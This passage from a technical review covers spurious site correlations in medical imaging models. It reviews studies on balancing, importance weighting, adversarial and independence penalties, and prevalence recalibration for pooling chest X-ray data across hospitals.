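Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights favouring one animal by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear effect. Undersampling one animal had a lasting effect, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct it.

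A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation, or weight decay) preserved some of the effect of weighting, presumably because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton point out that this makes the strength of the correction depend on an unrelated setting. The effect can also fade slowly. A language model that researchers usually fine-tune for three or four passes needed more than 100 before the effects of extreme weights settled.

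*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained formally why the effect of weighting fades. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that oversampling is equivalent to weighting on average, so it should have the same weakness. Undersampling is different because it changes which images the network has to fit.

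Fading weights matter here because a network that fits every training film may do so by relying on the hospital. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that such networks tend towards solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible. A network that relied on the hospital would have to memorise only the misaligned films, whereas one that relied on the lungs would have to memorise every film whose lungs are hard to read. Relying on the hospital therefore takes less memorising when the hospital's signature is clear, the lungs are ambiguous and misaligned films are few.

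They tested this on celebrity photographs, where the label was blond hair and the misleading cue was gender. Blond men were rare, and the training loss gave extra weight to small groups. The smallest network could not fit all the training data and had an error of 25.6% on its worst group of test images. The larger networks fitted the training data perfectly and had lower average error, but their worst-group errors were above 60%. When they instead undersampled every group to the size of the smallest, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1% using 3.4% of the data.

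Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found a much smaller gap between undersampling and weighted sampling after careful tuning. Across two image and two text benchmarks, average worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with undersampling the groups and 78.4% with weighted sampling. When they ruled out early stopping and strong penalties, accuracy fell by 12 points with weighted sampling and by 1.5 with undersampling.

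Selecting the final model by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 17 points with weighted sampling and 10 with undersampling. For pooled hospital data, this suggests checking misaligned cases separately when deciding when to stop training.

More recent work supports weighting with early stopping but finds that undersampling can fail too. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks for much longer than usual, balancing the labels but not the misleading cues. On the two most imbalanced of their benchmarks, weighting and oversampling did no better by the end of training than no balancing, though well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent their performance from collapsing. Undersampling did badly when the larger class contained a small but important group. In a set of bird photographs, cutting the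 number of land birds to less than a third also removed most of the few land birds pictured over water. A random cut to the NIH's negative films could likewise remove most of the examples from a small ward.

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise between undersampling the common class and sampling the rare class more often, using some of each. It beat the other balancing methods on two of three benchmarks. In the NIH data, keeping ten negative films for each positive one would leave 14,883 films. Each positive film would then have to appear about five times, instead of 43, to match Mount Sinai's prevalence. The benchmarks used photographs and text, so applying the method to these films is an extrapolation.

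### Adding a second hospital in 108 settings

If balancing costs so much data, it is worth asking whether the second hospital helps at all. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, compared training on one chest film dataset with training on two. They treated each of four public datasets as a hospital and used nine labels:

| Label | MIMIC-CXR (243,000 films) | CheXpert (192,000) | NIH (113,000) | PadChest (100,000) |
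|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Oedema | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Effusion | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Atelectasis | 20.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Consolidation | 4.7% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 50.7% | 70.4% | 28.0% | 23.0% |
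| No finding | 34.8% | 9.0% | 53.7% | 36.1% |

The researchers used each of the four datasets in turn as the starting hospital and added each of the other three to it separately. With nine labels, this made 108 settings. In each setting, they trained DenseNet-121 networks from three random starting points, first on the starting hospital alone and then on both hospitals.

They tested every network on held-out films from both hospitals and calculated its accuracy separately for each hospital's diseased and healthy films. Their main measure was the lowest of these four accuracies, the *worst-group accuracy*. Unlike a pooled AUC, it cannot rise just because the network scores one hospital's films higher than the other's.

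Adding the second hospital lowered the worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. This is surprising because the test included films from the added hospital, which should have favoured the network trained on such films.

Adding data from another hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly, but it seldom helped and often hurt with pneumonia, although the prevalence of both diseases differed considerably between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so the network gains more from using the hospital as a clue. That fits the calculation from Bayes' rule, in which the offset matters most for ambiguous films. For most diseases, adding a hospital also did more harm when its prevalence was low compared with the starting hospital's.

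Part of the benefit of pooling came from having more films. When the researchers cut the combined training set to the size of the starting hospital's, pooling did harm in 51% of settings.

Compton and colleagues compared aligned and misaligned cases to test whether the networks were using the site. In 37 of the 47 harmful settings, adding the second hospital raised accuracy on aligned cases and lowered it on misaligned ones. In 44 of the 47, the worst group was misaligned.

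The pattern of 37 in 47 is stronger evidence than the fall in worst-group accuracy alone. Adding a hospital with few positive films may lower the network's scores for all films, and at a fixed threshold it will then miss more disease even if it cannot tell the hospitals apart. But this would affect diseased films at both hospitals in the same direction, even though one group is aligned and the other misaligned. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that a network trained at one hospital scores all of a second hospital's films too high because they look unfamiliar. Correcting that error could also help aligned cases at the expense of misaligned ones.

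To measure how much the networks encoded the hospital, the researchers also trained linear probes to identify which of two hospitals a film came from, using each network's internal features. They did this separately for diseased and healthy films. The probes distinguished every pair of hospitals almost perfectly, even hospitals whose films weren't used to train the network. The same features gave only 70 to 80% accuracy for disease. As a check, the researchers ran the procedure on films from a single hospital, and the probes did no better than chance.

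Networks trained on data from one hospital had no difference in prevalence between hospitals to learn from, yet they encoded the hospital just as clearly. The evidence that a network relies on the hospital therefore has to come from the changes in accuracy.

Compton and colleagues found the signature even in tiny pieces of film. A network trained to name the dataset was 99.9% accurate with the whole film, 90.4% with only the central 32 by 32 pixels, and 73.0% with the central 8 by 8, compared with 25% by guessing. The 8 by 8 crop was still enough to separate MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from the NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy.

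### What balancing achieved in the same settings

Compton and colleagues then balanced each pair by undersampling, usually by discarding healthy films from the hospital with the lower prevalence. The table shows how many settings gave the balanced pool the higher worst-group accuracy. The figures 54 and 87 follow from their separate results for each added dataset.

| Balanced pool compared with | Where pooling had hurt (47) | Where pooling had helped (61) | All settings (108) |
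|---|---|---|---|
| The same two hospitals, unbalanced | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| The starting hospital alone | 33 | 54 | 87 |

In the 47 settings where pooling had hurt, balancing almost always reduced the damage, but the starting hospital alone was still better in 14. In the 61 settings where pooling had helped, balancing gave a worse result than the unbalanced pool in 26, and in seven of those the result was also worse than with the starting hospital alone.

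The loss of data explains some of these failures. When the researchers gave the balanced and unbalanced pools the same number of films, balancing did harm in 16% of settings instead of about a quarter. Balancing helped most where prevalence differed most between the two hospitals, regardless of which hospital had the higher prevalence.

Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, even though the hospital could be predicted slightly less accurately from the networks trained on that label (93%) than from the others (99%). Compton and colleagues connect this with a theoretical result that hospital and label can be dependent given the image even when prevalence is equal across hospitals.

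Because the researchers raised the lower prevalence to match the higher one, balancing also increased the overall share of positive films. For oedema in CheXpert and PadChest, that share would have risen from about 18% to 26%. A network trained on more positives calls more films positive, which raises worst-group accuracy when the worst group is a diseased one. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with the hospital. The five cohorts engineered by Zech and colleagues avoid this problem because they all had an overall prevalence of 5%. The balanced network did best at the outside hospital there too, though with wide confidence intervals.

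Compton and colleagues tested only undersampling. They also used a measure that ignored the hospital to decide when to stop training. Judging by the benchmarks of Idrissi and colleagues, this may have put the pooled networks at a disadvantage.

### Choosing hospitals and images by similarity

Another approach is to add only hospitals whose data resemble the target's. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tried this in *The Data Addition Dilemma* with records from 12 US intensive-care units. Their models used the first 24 hours of data to predict death, and each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. They tested each model at only one hospital, so a site offset could not inflate the AUC.

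Adding one hospital's data raised the AUC by 0.08 at one target hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at another. To predict which additions would help, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the candidate hospital's patients from the target's. Their score is the average probability with which the classifier identifies the candidate's patients. A score near 0.5 means the two hospitals look alike, and a score near 1 means they are easy to tell apart.

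At one hospital, a model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals made no difference. These gaps are small for test sets of 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died. Across all pairs of hospitals, the score correlated only weakly with how well a model transferred (−0.30), accounting for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and mortality were even weaker predictors.

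The score may not be very useful for chest films. Compton and colleagues could use the images to tell almost any two hospitals apart, so nearly every pair would score close to 1. A score based on features of the lungs, or on how well a model trained at one hospital ranks patients at the other, might be more informative.

Matching selects individual images or patients. Researchers can match patients within each site on recorded characteristics such as sex and age, as Schuler and Schuler did with their mice, though this left them only 924 of 5,814 scans. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pooling*, match on features of the images instead. Their method keeps a running average of the features of normal images and another for abnormal ones, and adds a new image to an average only if its features are close enough to that average.

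In their theory, matching does better than both pooling everything and random undersampling. As the number of hospitals grows, the pooled data keep all the variation between hospitals, whereas the matched data keep only the variation within them. But the theory assumes that the model will be used at an average hospital. A real new hospital will have peculiarities, and training on varied hospitals may help the model handle them.

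Roy and colleagues tested the method on six medical datasets, including brain scans, retinal scans, chest films and tissue slides. They trained on some datasets and looked for abnormalities in another that was left out of training. The method had a higher AUC than the best competing method on chest films (0.749 compared with 0.709) but a lower one on tissue slides (0.754 compared with 0.803). It was also slightly behind on liver scans, and its lead on the other three datasets was less than 0.003. The system also included a new loss function and a way of reweighting features, so the gains may not come from matching.

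Matching films on appearance cannot replace balancing prevalence, because two hospitals' matched films could look much alike and still have very different rates of disease.

### Pooling as is, balancing or leaving a site out

Pooling without correction is reasonable when a finding's prevalence hardly differs between the groups being pooled. At Mount Sinai, predicting the finding from the ward alone gave an AUC of only 0.51, so balancing the wards would discard films for almost no benefit. Pooling without correction is also reasonable if the model will be used only at the pooled hospitals and the differences in prevalence come from their patients and will last.

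Training data for a model meant for other hospitals needs balancing when prevalence differs clearly between sites and every site has enough images of both labels. No study has established how many are enough. Idrissi and colleagues used bird photographs in which the smallest group had 56 images. Undersampling all four groups to that size still gave the best worst-group accuracy of any method they tried. Pneumonia is much harder to recognise than a water bird, so a hospital dataset would probably need far more images.

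Undersampling is the safer starting point because its effect does not depend on when training stops. If full undersampling would remove nearly all of one hospital's films, partial undersampling with batch quotas keeps more of them. Training should then stop early, at a point chosen by performance on misaligned cases.

A site is better left out when it has only one label, or so few images of one label that a balanced set would depend on a handful of patients. It is also better left out if its readers define the disease differently. Equalising the share of positive films does not make "pneumonia" mean the same thing at both hospitals, so a network can still predict the labels better by identifying which hospital an image came from.

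For cases in between, prevalence gaps and similarity scores don't predict the outcome well enough to decide whether to include the second hospital. A team can train one network on the main hospital, one on the full pool and one on the balanced pool, then compare their AUCs within each hospital and their accuracy on misaligned cases. If the network trained on the balanced pool does no better than the one trained on the main hospital alone, the second hospital is more useful as a test site.

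The Indiana films, which Zech and colleagues used only for testing, are a clear case for leaving a site out. Only 39 of the 3,807 showed pneumonia, so undersampling to Mount Sinai's prevalence would have kept 114 films.

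## Training a model to ignore the hospital

Even a network trained on balanced films can give scores that depend on the hospital, because some features of an image vary with both the disease and the scanner. Several training methods therefore add a penalty to the loss when the network's features carry information about the hospital.

### Features that mix disease and site

Suppose pneumonia makes two regions of a film whiter, while a scanner setting makes the first region darker and the second whiter. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give a numerical example with this structure. It has a quantity to predict, y, which could stand for the severity of the disease, and a *nuisance*, z, which could stand for the scanner setting. All the quantities follow normal distributions:

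| Quantity | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 1 |
| z | a × y | 0.5 |
| First feature, x₁ | y − z | 1.5 |
| Second feature, x₂ | y + z | 0.5 |

The number a sets the strength of the link between nuisance and disease. In balanced data it is 0.

With a = 0, the two features have total variances of 3 and 2 and a covariance of 0.5, and each has a covariance of 1 with y. The best prediction of y is then 0.26x₁ + 0.43x₂. Raising z by one unit lowers x₁ by one and raises x₂ by one, so the prediction goes up by 0.17 although the disease has not changed. Equal weights would cancel the effect, but the second feature is less noisy and earns a larger weight. (An appendix to the paper gives the weights as 0.2 and 0.4, because it treats the noise in the two features as independent when both contain z.)

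z cancels in the sum x₁ + x₂, which leaves 2y plus noise. The next table gives the average squared error of three predictors, calculated from the definitions above. The first comes from standard training on data with a = 1, the second from balanced data, and the third uses only the sum. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| Link between nuisance and disease (a) | Standard training | Balanced training | Sum of the features |
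|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| −4 | 3.10 | 1.21 | 0.33 |

Balancing prevents most of the damage when the link reverses, and on balanced data it does slightly better than the sum. But its error still depends on a, and when the reversed link is strong enough, balancing does worse than ignoring the features altogether. Mixed features may also explain some of the cases where balancing failed for Compton and colleagues.

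### Nuisance-randomised distillation

The method that Puli and colleagues propose has two steps. *Nuisance randomisation* makes the label and the nuisance independent, either with the balancing weights from the previous section or by generating artificial images for each combination of label and nuisance. *Distillation* then trains a network on the result to maximise

log-likelihood of the label, given the features − λ × I(label and features; nuisance)

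Here I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second network, the critic, estimates I by learning to distinguish real combinations of label, features and nuisance from combinations whose nuisance comes from a different image. If the two kinds look alike, the penalty is close to zero. In the Gaussian example, requiring full independence would exclude the weights 0.26 and 0.43 but allow the sum.

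The method is based on a theorem about sets of features that, on the randomised data, predict the label as well alone as they do together with the nuisance. Such features always predict at least as well as predicting without the image, however the link between nuisance and label changes. The most informative of these sets predicts best among them under every possible link.

The theorem assumes that images with a given label and nuisance look the same before and after the change, and that the overall prevalence stays the same or is known. It also assumes that every label occurs with every value of the nuisance, which rules out label nesting. A third hospital with an unfamiliar scanner adds a new value of the nuisance, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply there.

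The penalty is also stricter than the theorem requires. For example, a shadow might appear on 90% of diseased and 10% of healthy images from a sharp scanner, but on half of both from a blurred one. The best predictor would use the shadow on sharp images and give every blurred image a 50% probability of disease. Its scores would reveal which scanner made the image, so the penalty rules them out, even though using the scanner this way does no harm. Puli and colleagues use an example with these numbers to prove that the stricter requirement can reduce accuracy.

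The researchers tested the method on chest films in which hospital correlated with diagnosis. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia films came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. The test set reversed these proportions. Each set had equal numbers of pneumonia and healthy films, so a rule that used only the hospital would be right 90% of the time on the training set and 10% on the test set. The researchers shrank the films to 32 × 32 pixels and used the four-pixel border as the nuisance because it shows no lung.

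| Method | Accuracy on held-out films like the training set's | Accuracy with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89% | 37% |
| Distillation with generated images | 70% | 41% |
| Distillation with weights | 75% | 61% |

If accuracy on each kind of case was the same in both sets, the network correctly classified about 95% of aligned cases and 30% of misaligned ones after standard training, and about 77% and 59% after distillation with weights. The gap shrank from about 65 points to 18, so the network still relied on the source to some extent. On an equal mixture of the two, accuracy would have risen only from about 63% to 68%.

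The researchers did not test a network trained with the weights alone, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the penalty from the benefit of balancing. They also consider the accuracy of both methods too low for clinical use.

The border stood in for everything the hospitals did differently. Cutting it off did not help, and standard training on the remaining pixels reached only 39% on the reversed test set. Such a stand-in is useful when nobody has recorded the scanner, but it makes the weights harder to estimate. A network that memorises the training films would predict each film's label from its border with complete confidence, so every film would get the same weight. Puli and colleagues avoid this by splitting the films into parts and calculating each part's weights with a network trained on the others.

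The strength of the penalty, λ, also has to be chosen carefully. When the researchers raised it from 1 to 5 on a set of bird photographs and on a simulated dataset, some runs did no better than guessing.

### Gradient reversal

Adversarial training is an older way to discourage features that reveal the site. The network has a shared part that turns the image into features, and two classifiers that read those features. One predicts the diagnosis and the other, the *adversary*, predicts the site. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, write the loss for the shared part as

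error in predicting the diagnosis − λ × error in predicting the site

The minus sign rewards features from which the adversary cannot predict the site. The adversary learns by lowering its own error, so training keeps testing the features against an updated site classifier.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the features and the adversary lets both parts learn in one pass. The layer passes the features to the adversary unchanged. It flips the sign of the corrections that come back from the adversary and scales them by λ before they reach the shared part.

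The value of λ determines whether training strengthens or weakens a feature that carries information about both disease and site. Suppose strengthening such a feature slightly would lower the diagnosis error by 0.3 and the site error by 0.5. With λ = 1, the loss changes by −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so training weakens the feature. With λ = 0.5, the loss changes by −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, so training strengthens the feature even though it helps to identify the site.

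### Independence outright or within each label

An adversary trained on all the films pushes the features towards the same distribution at every hospital. This is the wrong goal when prevalence differs, because a good pneumonia detector should respond more often at the hospital with more pneumonia.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a classifier calls the same share of films positive at two sites, its error rates at the two sites add up to at least the difference in prevalence. This is because the error rate at each site is at least the gap between the share of films called positive and the share that are positive.

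Prevalence is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, so a classifier that calls 10% of films positive at both must be wrong on at least 24.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 8.8% of the NIH's. These minimums add up to 33 points, the gap in prevalence, and no other shared rate gives a lower total. At least one hospital must therefore have an error rate of at least half the gap, or 16.5%. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) draws the same conclusion. Across the pooled films, the lowest possible error with a shared rate is 9.1%, hardly better than the 10.3% from calling every film negative.

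The bound assumes one threshold for all hospitals. Scoring each film by its percentile among films from the same hospital could avoid it. The scores would have the same distribution at every hospital and could still rank patients perfectly within each one. With perfect ranking, the positive films would begin at about the 66th percentile at Mount Sinai and the 99th at the NIH. But the network would have to recognise the hospital to work out the percentile from the image alone. The penalty can therefore lead a network to discard information about disease or to use the site signature to apply an offset in the opposite direction. Subtracting each site's average, as in the ComBat example without the disease term, applies such an offset.

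Real adversaries rarely make the features completely independent of the site. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a more general bound that covers partial success:

sum of the two error rates ≥ ½ × (distance between the label distributions − distance between the feature distributions)²

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound holds when the distance between the labels is at least as large as the distance between the features. For Mount Sinai and the NIH, the distance between the labels is 0.40. If the features have identical distributions, the bound is 8 points, much weaker than the 33 from the simpler argument. If the distance between the features is 0.2, the bound falls to 2 points. A mild penalty may therefore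 add little error, though the bound does not guarantee this.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with gradient reversal on one collection of digit images and tested them on another in which the digits occurred in different proportions. Accuracy on the second collection rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training data kept improving. This fits the theory, although other effects of long training could contribute to the decline.

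Outright independence can be unsafe even when prevalence is equal. In a second example from the same paper, half the cases at each site are positive, and a simple shift gives the two sites identical feature distributions. But the shift places the diseased cases from one site on top of the healthy cases from the other, so any classifier's error rates at the two sites add up to 100%. This can happen when only one site has labels. If both sites had labels, these features would produce a high diagnosis error, and training would avoid them.

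A better goal is to make the features independent of the site *within each label*, so that pneumonia films have the same distribution of features at both hospitals, and healthy films do too. A perfect classifier meets this requirement however much the prevalence of pneumonia differs between the hospitals. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that seek independence across all labels together "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ, and proposes matching the feature distributions within each label instead.

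To make features independent of the site within each label, researchers can train a separate adversary on each label's films or balance the data first. On balanced data, features that are independent of the site within each label are also independent of it overall, so the two goals no longer conflict. The penalty in nuisance-randomised distillation amounts to the same within-label requirement.

Suppose a classifier meets the requirement with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% at both hospitals. It calls 34% of Mount Sinai's films positive and 11% of the NIH's. A positive call is right 81% of the time at Mount Sinai but only 9% of the time at the NIH, so a clinician still needs to know the prevalence to interpret the result.

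Requiring features to be the same across hospitals can also remove real information. If Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients are sicker than the NIH's, their lungs should look worse, and forcing the two groups to have the same features hides part of that difference. A within-label adversary doesn't work with label nesting, where all the images with a given label come from one hospital, because there are no images from other hospitals to compare them with.

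### CF-Net and the choice of label

*Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) presents CF-Net, an early medical version of within-label training. The main example was detecting HIV infection from brain scans. Age was the confounder, since the 122 patients averaged 51 years and the 223 healthy volunteers 45. HIV may speed up the ageing of the brain, so training the adversary on everyone could remove signs of the infection along with signs of age. The researchers therefore trained the adversary to predict age using only the healthy volunteers.

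They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for patients and for healthy volunteers:

| Test group | Standard network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Patients and volunteers matched for age | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Younger half of the matched group | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Older half of the matched group | 75.3% | 82.4% |

The gains in the matched group and in its younger half were statistically significant, but the other two gains were not. CF-Net found 63% of the younger patients, while the standard network found only 36%, presumably because it treated a young-looking brain as a sign of health.

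The researchers then trained a new age predictor on each network's features, using data from healthy volunteers. The correlation between predicted and true age was 0.95 for the standard network and 0.12 for CF-Net.

A second experiment compared within-label training with outright independence more directly. The task was to identify the sex of 674 adolescents from brain scans, and the confounder was their stage of puberty, which was more advanced in the girls. The table gives balanced accuracy again:

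| Films used to train the adversary | Everyone | Matched for puberty | Matched, early puberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% |
| Boys and girls | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% |
| Girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% |

Training the adversary on both sexes made the network worse in every group, as expected from the theory. But training it on girls only was almost as harmful, so limiting the adversary to one label does not guarantee success. The theory requires independence within both labels, and training on one does not enforce it in the other. The study does not explain why boys were the better choice. A team pooling hospitals would also have to choose which label to train the adversary on, and would need a matched test set to decide.

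### Penalties compared in a benchmark

Müller and Berens compared adversarial training with three methods that split the features into two sets. The first set predicts the diagnosis and the second predicts the confounder, while a penalty discourages any relationship between the sets. The methods differ in how they measure that relationship:

- *Distance correlation* takes every pair of images in a batch and compares how far apart they are in the first set of features with how far apart they are in the second. It is zero only if the two sets are independent.
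- Mutual information is also zero only for independent sets. An additional network estimates it during training, which is slow.
- *Maximum mean discrepancy* measures how much two distributions differ.

The last of these is a doubtful choice for this purpose, because two sets of features can have identical distributions and still be completely dependent, for instance if one is a copy of the other.

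The researchers also tried *rebalancing*, which here means oversampling the rare combinations of label and confounder, both alone and with each of the other methods. They used three tasks: distinguishing low from high digits with thick or thin handwriting as the confounder, detecting pleural effusion on CheXpert films with the patient's sex as the confounder, and detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) on retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the confounder. In training, 95% of the cases were aligned. The hardest test reversed this, so that 95% were misaligned. The AUCs on that test for the two medical tasks were:

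| Method | Effusion | Effusion, with rebalancing | Drusen | Drusen, with rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Adversary | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Müller and Berens conclude that rebalancing with distance correlation performed most consistently across the three tasks. But on the chest films, its AUC was only 0.01 higher than that of rebalancing alone, far less than the variation between training runs. Adding an adversary to rebalancing lowered the AUC there from 0.84 to 0.72. Most of the evidence for adding a penalty comes from the retinal scans, where distance correlation raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made it much more stable.

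The bound from Zhao and Gordon helps explain why the penalties needed rebalancing. With 95% of cases aligned, the prevalence was about 95% in one group and 5% in the other. If a classifier's predictions were independent of the group, its error rates in the two groups would add up to at least 90 percentage points on the training data. Splitting the features has the same problem, because a set that identifies effusion and a set that identifies sex must be related whenever effusion and sex are. Rebalancing removes this conflict. Mutual information worked equally well without rebalancing, which this argument does not explain.

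The benchmark also tested how well a probe could identify the confounder from the features meant for the diagnosis, with guessing correct 50% of the time. On the chest films, the probe identified the patient's sex 85% of the time after standard training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. Adding distance correlation made the features encode much less about sex but barely changed the AUC on the reversed test. On the retinal scans, the probe identified the artificial filter 96% of the time after rebalancing with maximum mean discrepancy, more often than after standard training. This would be expected if the penalty matched the distributions without making the features independent.

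How much each method helped depended on how strongly the confounder and the label were linked in training. On the digits, the methods gained little over standard training until the two were aligned in 85% of cases, and at 98% the best methods gained 25 to 30 AUC points on the reversed test. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points. On the chest films, several methods already helped at 70 to 85%, but the adversary without rebalancing got worse above 90%.

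The odds of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH differ by a factor of 43, which would correspond to about 87% aligned cases in the benchmark's design, in the middle of this range. The main results use 95% aligned cases, equivalent to a factor of 361 and close to label nesting, so they may overstate how much a penalty would help for hospitals like these.

Rebalancing was also the fastest remedy. Training on the chest films took two minutes with rebalancing, three with rebalancing and distance correlation, and 52 with mutual information alone. The networks reduced each image to only four features, two for the diagnosis and two for the confounder. An ordinary classifier has hundreds of features, which makes dependence much harder to measure, so the penalties may work less well there.

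### Tests with the source as the confounder

Most of these experiments used age, sex or an artificial mark as the confounder. A hospital is probably harder to hide than any of these because its signature combines many cues. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a network may start using another shortcut after training suppresses the first. Besides the chest film experiment by Puli and colleagues, one other test used the source of the images as the confounder.

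*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended the mutual-information method to several confounders at once. The network has one set of features for the main task and one for each confounder, and the penalty discourages any relationship between the first set and the others. In one experiment, the task was to tell whether a brain scan came from a younger or an older adult. The confounders were sex and the study that supplied the scan, either the German National Cohort or UK Biobank. In training, 90% of each age group came from one sex and one study.

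| Method | Accuracy with the training link | Accuracy with no link | Accuracy with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Distance correlation | 96.2% | 73.4% | 41.7% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

Fay and colleagues emphasise that MIMM-X lost only 1.4 points when the link reversed, whereas rebalancing lost 9.9. By that measure, MIMM-X relied less on sex and study. But rebalancing was 4.7 points more accurate when there was no link, and MIMM-X led by only 0.9 points on the 538 scans in the reversed test, too little to distinguish from chance. A network can also have a small drop because it is equally mediocre everywhere, so the drop alone is not enough to rank the methods. However, rebalancing more than tripled the size of the training set, which increased the computing time.

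The penalty's effectiveness also depended on the rest of the training procedure. MIMM-X adjusts the weight of each task's error during training so that the easily learned confounders do not dominate. Without that adjustment, accuracy on the reversed test fell from 82.8% to 33.2%.

A second experiment used CheXpert films, with sex and age as the confounders. MIMM-X and rebalancing scored within 0.1 points of each other on both the balanced and the reversed tests. Unlike in the first experiment, MIMM-X had the larger drop when the training link was reversed, from 86.3% to 70.4%, compared with 77.7% to 70.3% for rebalancing.

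The brain scan experiment is closer to the hospital problem than the tests with sex or age alone, but both the study and the person's sex were correlated with the label, so it does not show how well the method handles the study alone. The model also predicted age group rather than disease. A more informative test would add a within-label penalty to training on the balanced pairs of chest X-ray datasets that Compton and colleagues used, and compare accuracy on misaligned cases with and without the penalty. Until a team has made this comparison for its own hospitals, balancing is the better first step, and a penalty is worth keeping only if it improves on balancing alone.

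## Correcting scores for each hospital's prevalence after training

If a network has learned a site offset, a hospital can cancel it after training by adjusting the scores, without changing the network's features. This treats the offset as a *calibration* problem. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the disease occurs, so that 30% of films scored 0.3 show pneumonia. Zech and colleagues engineered their cohorts to test whether a network would calibrate its predictions to each hospital's baseline prevalence.

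Kina and Petersen base a remedy on this idea. If a network has fitted its scores to each group's own prevalence and is then used where the groups have equal prevalence, its scores will be too high in one group and too low in the other.

### Moving a score to a different prevalence

Suppose r is a calibrated score from a site with prevalence π. At a new prevalence π*, the score becomes

new score = (π* ÷ π) × r ÷ [(π* ÷ π) × r + ((1 − π*) ÷ (1 − π)) × (1 − r)]

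This applies Bayes' rule again, replacing the old prevalence in the score with the new one. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of films are positive, a score of 0.342 means that the appearance of the lungs gives no evidence either way. If we use the same 50% prevalence for every hospital, the first term is (0.5 ÷ 0.342) × 0.342 = 0.5 and the second is (0.5 ÷ 0.658) × 0.658 = 0.5, so the new score is 0.5. A score of 0.012 at the NIH, where prevalence is 1.2%, also becomes 0.5.

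| Likelihood ratio of the film | Score at Mount Sinai | Score at the NIH | Score at a common prevalence of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.342 | 0.012 | 0.50 |
| 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 82 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The common prevalence does not have to be 50%. Another value would change every score but leave the films in the same order.

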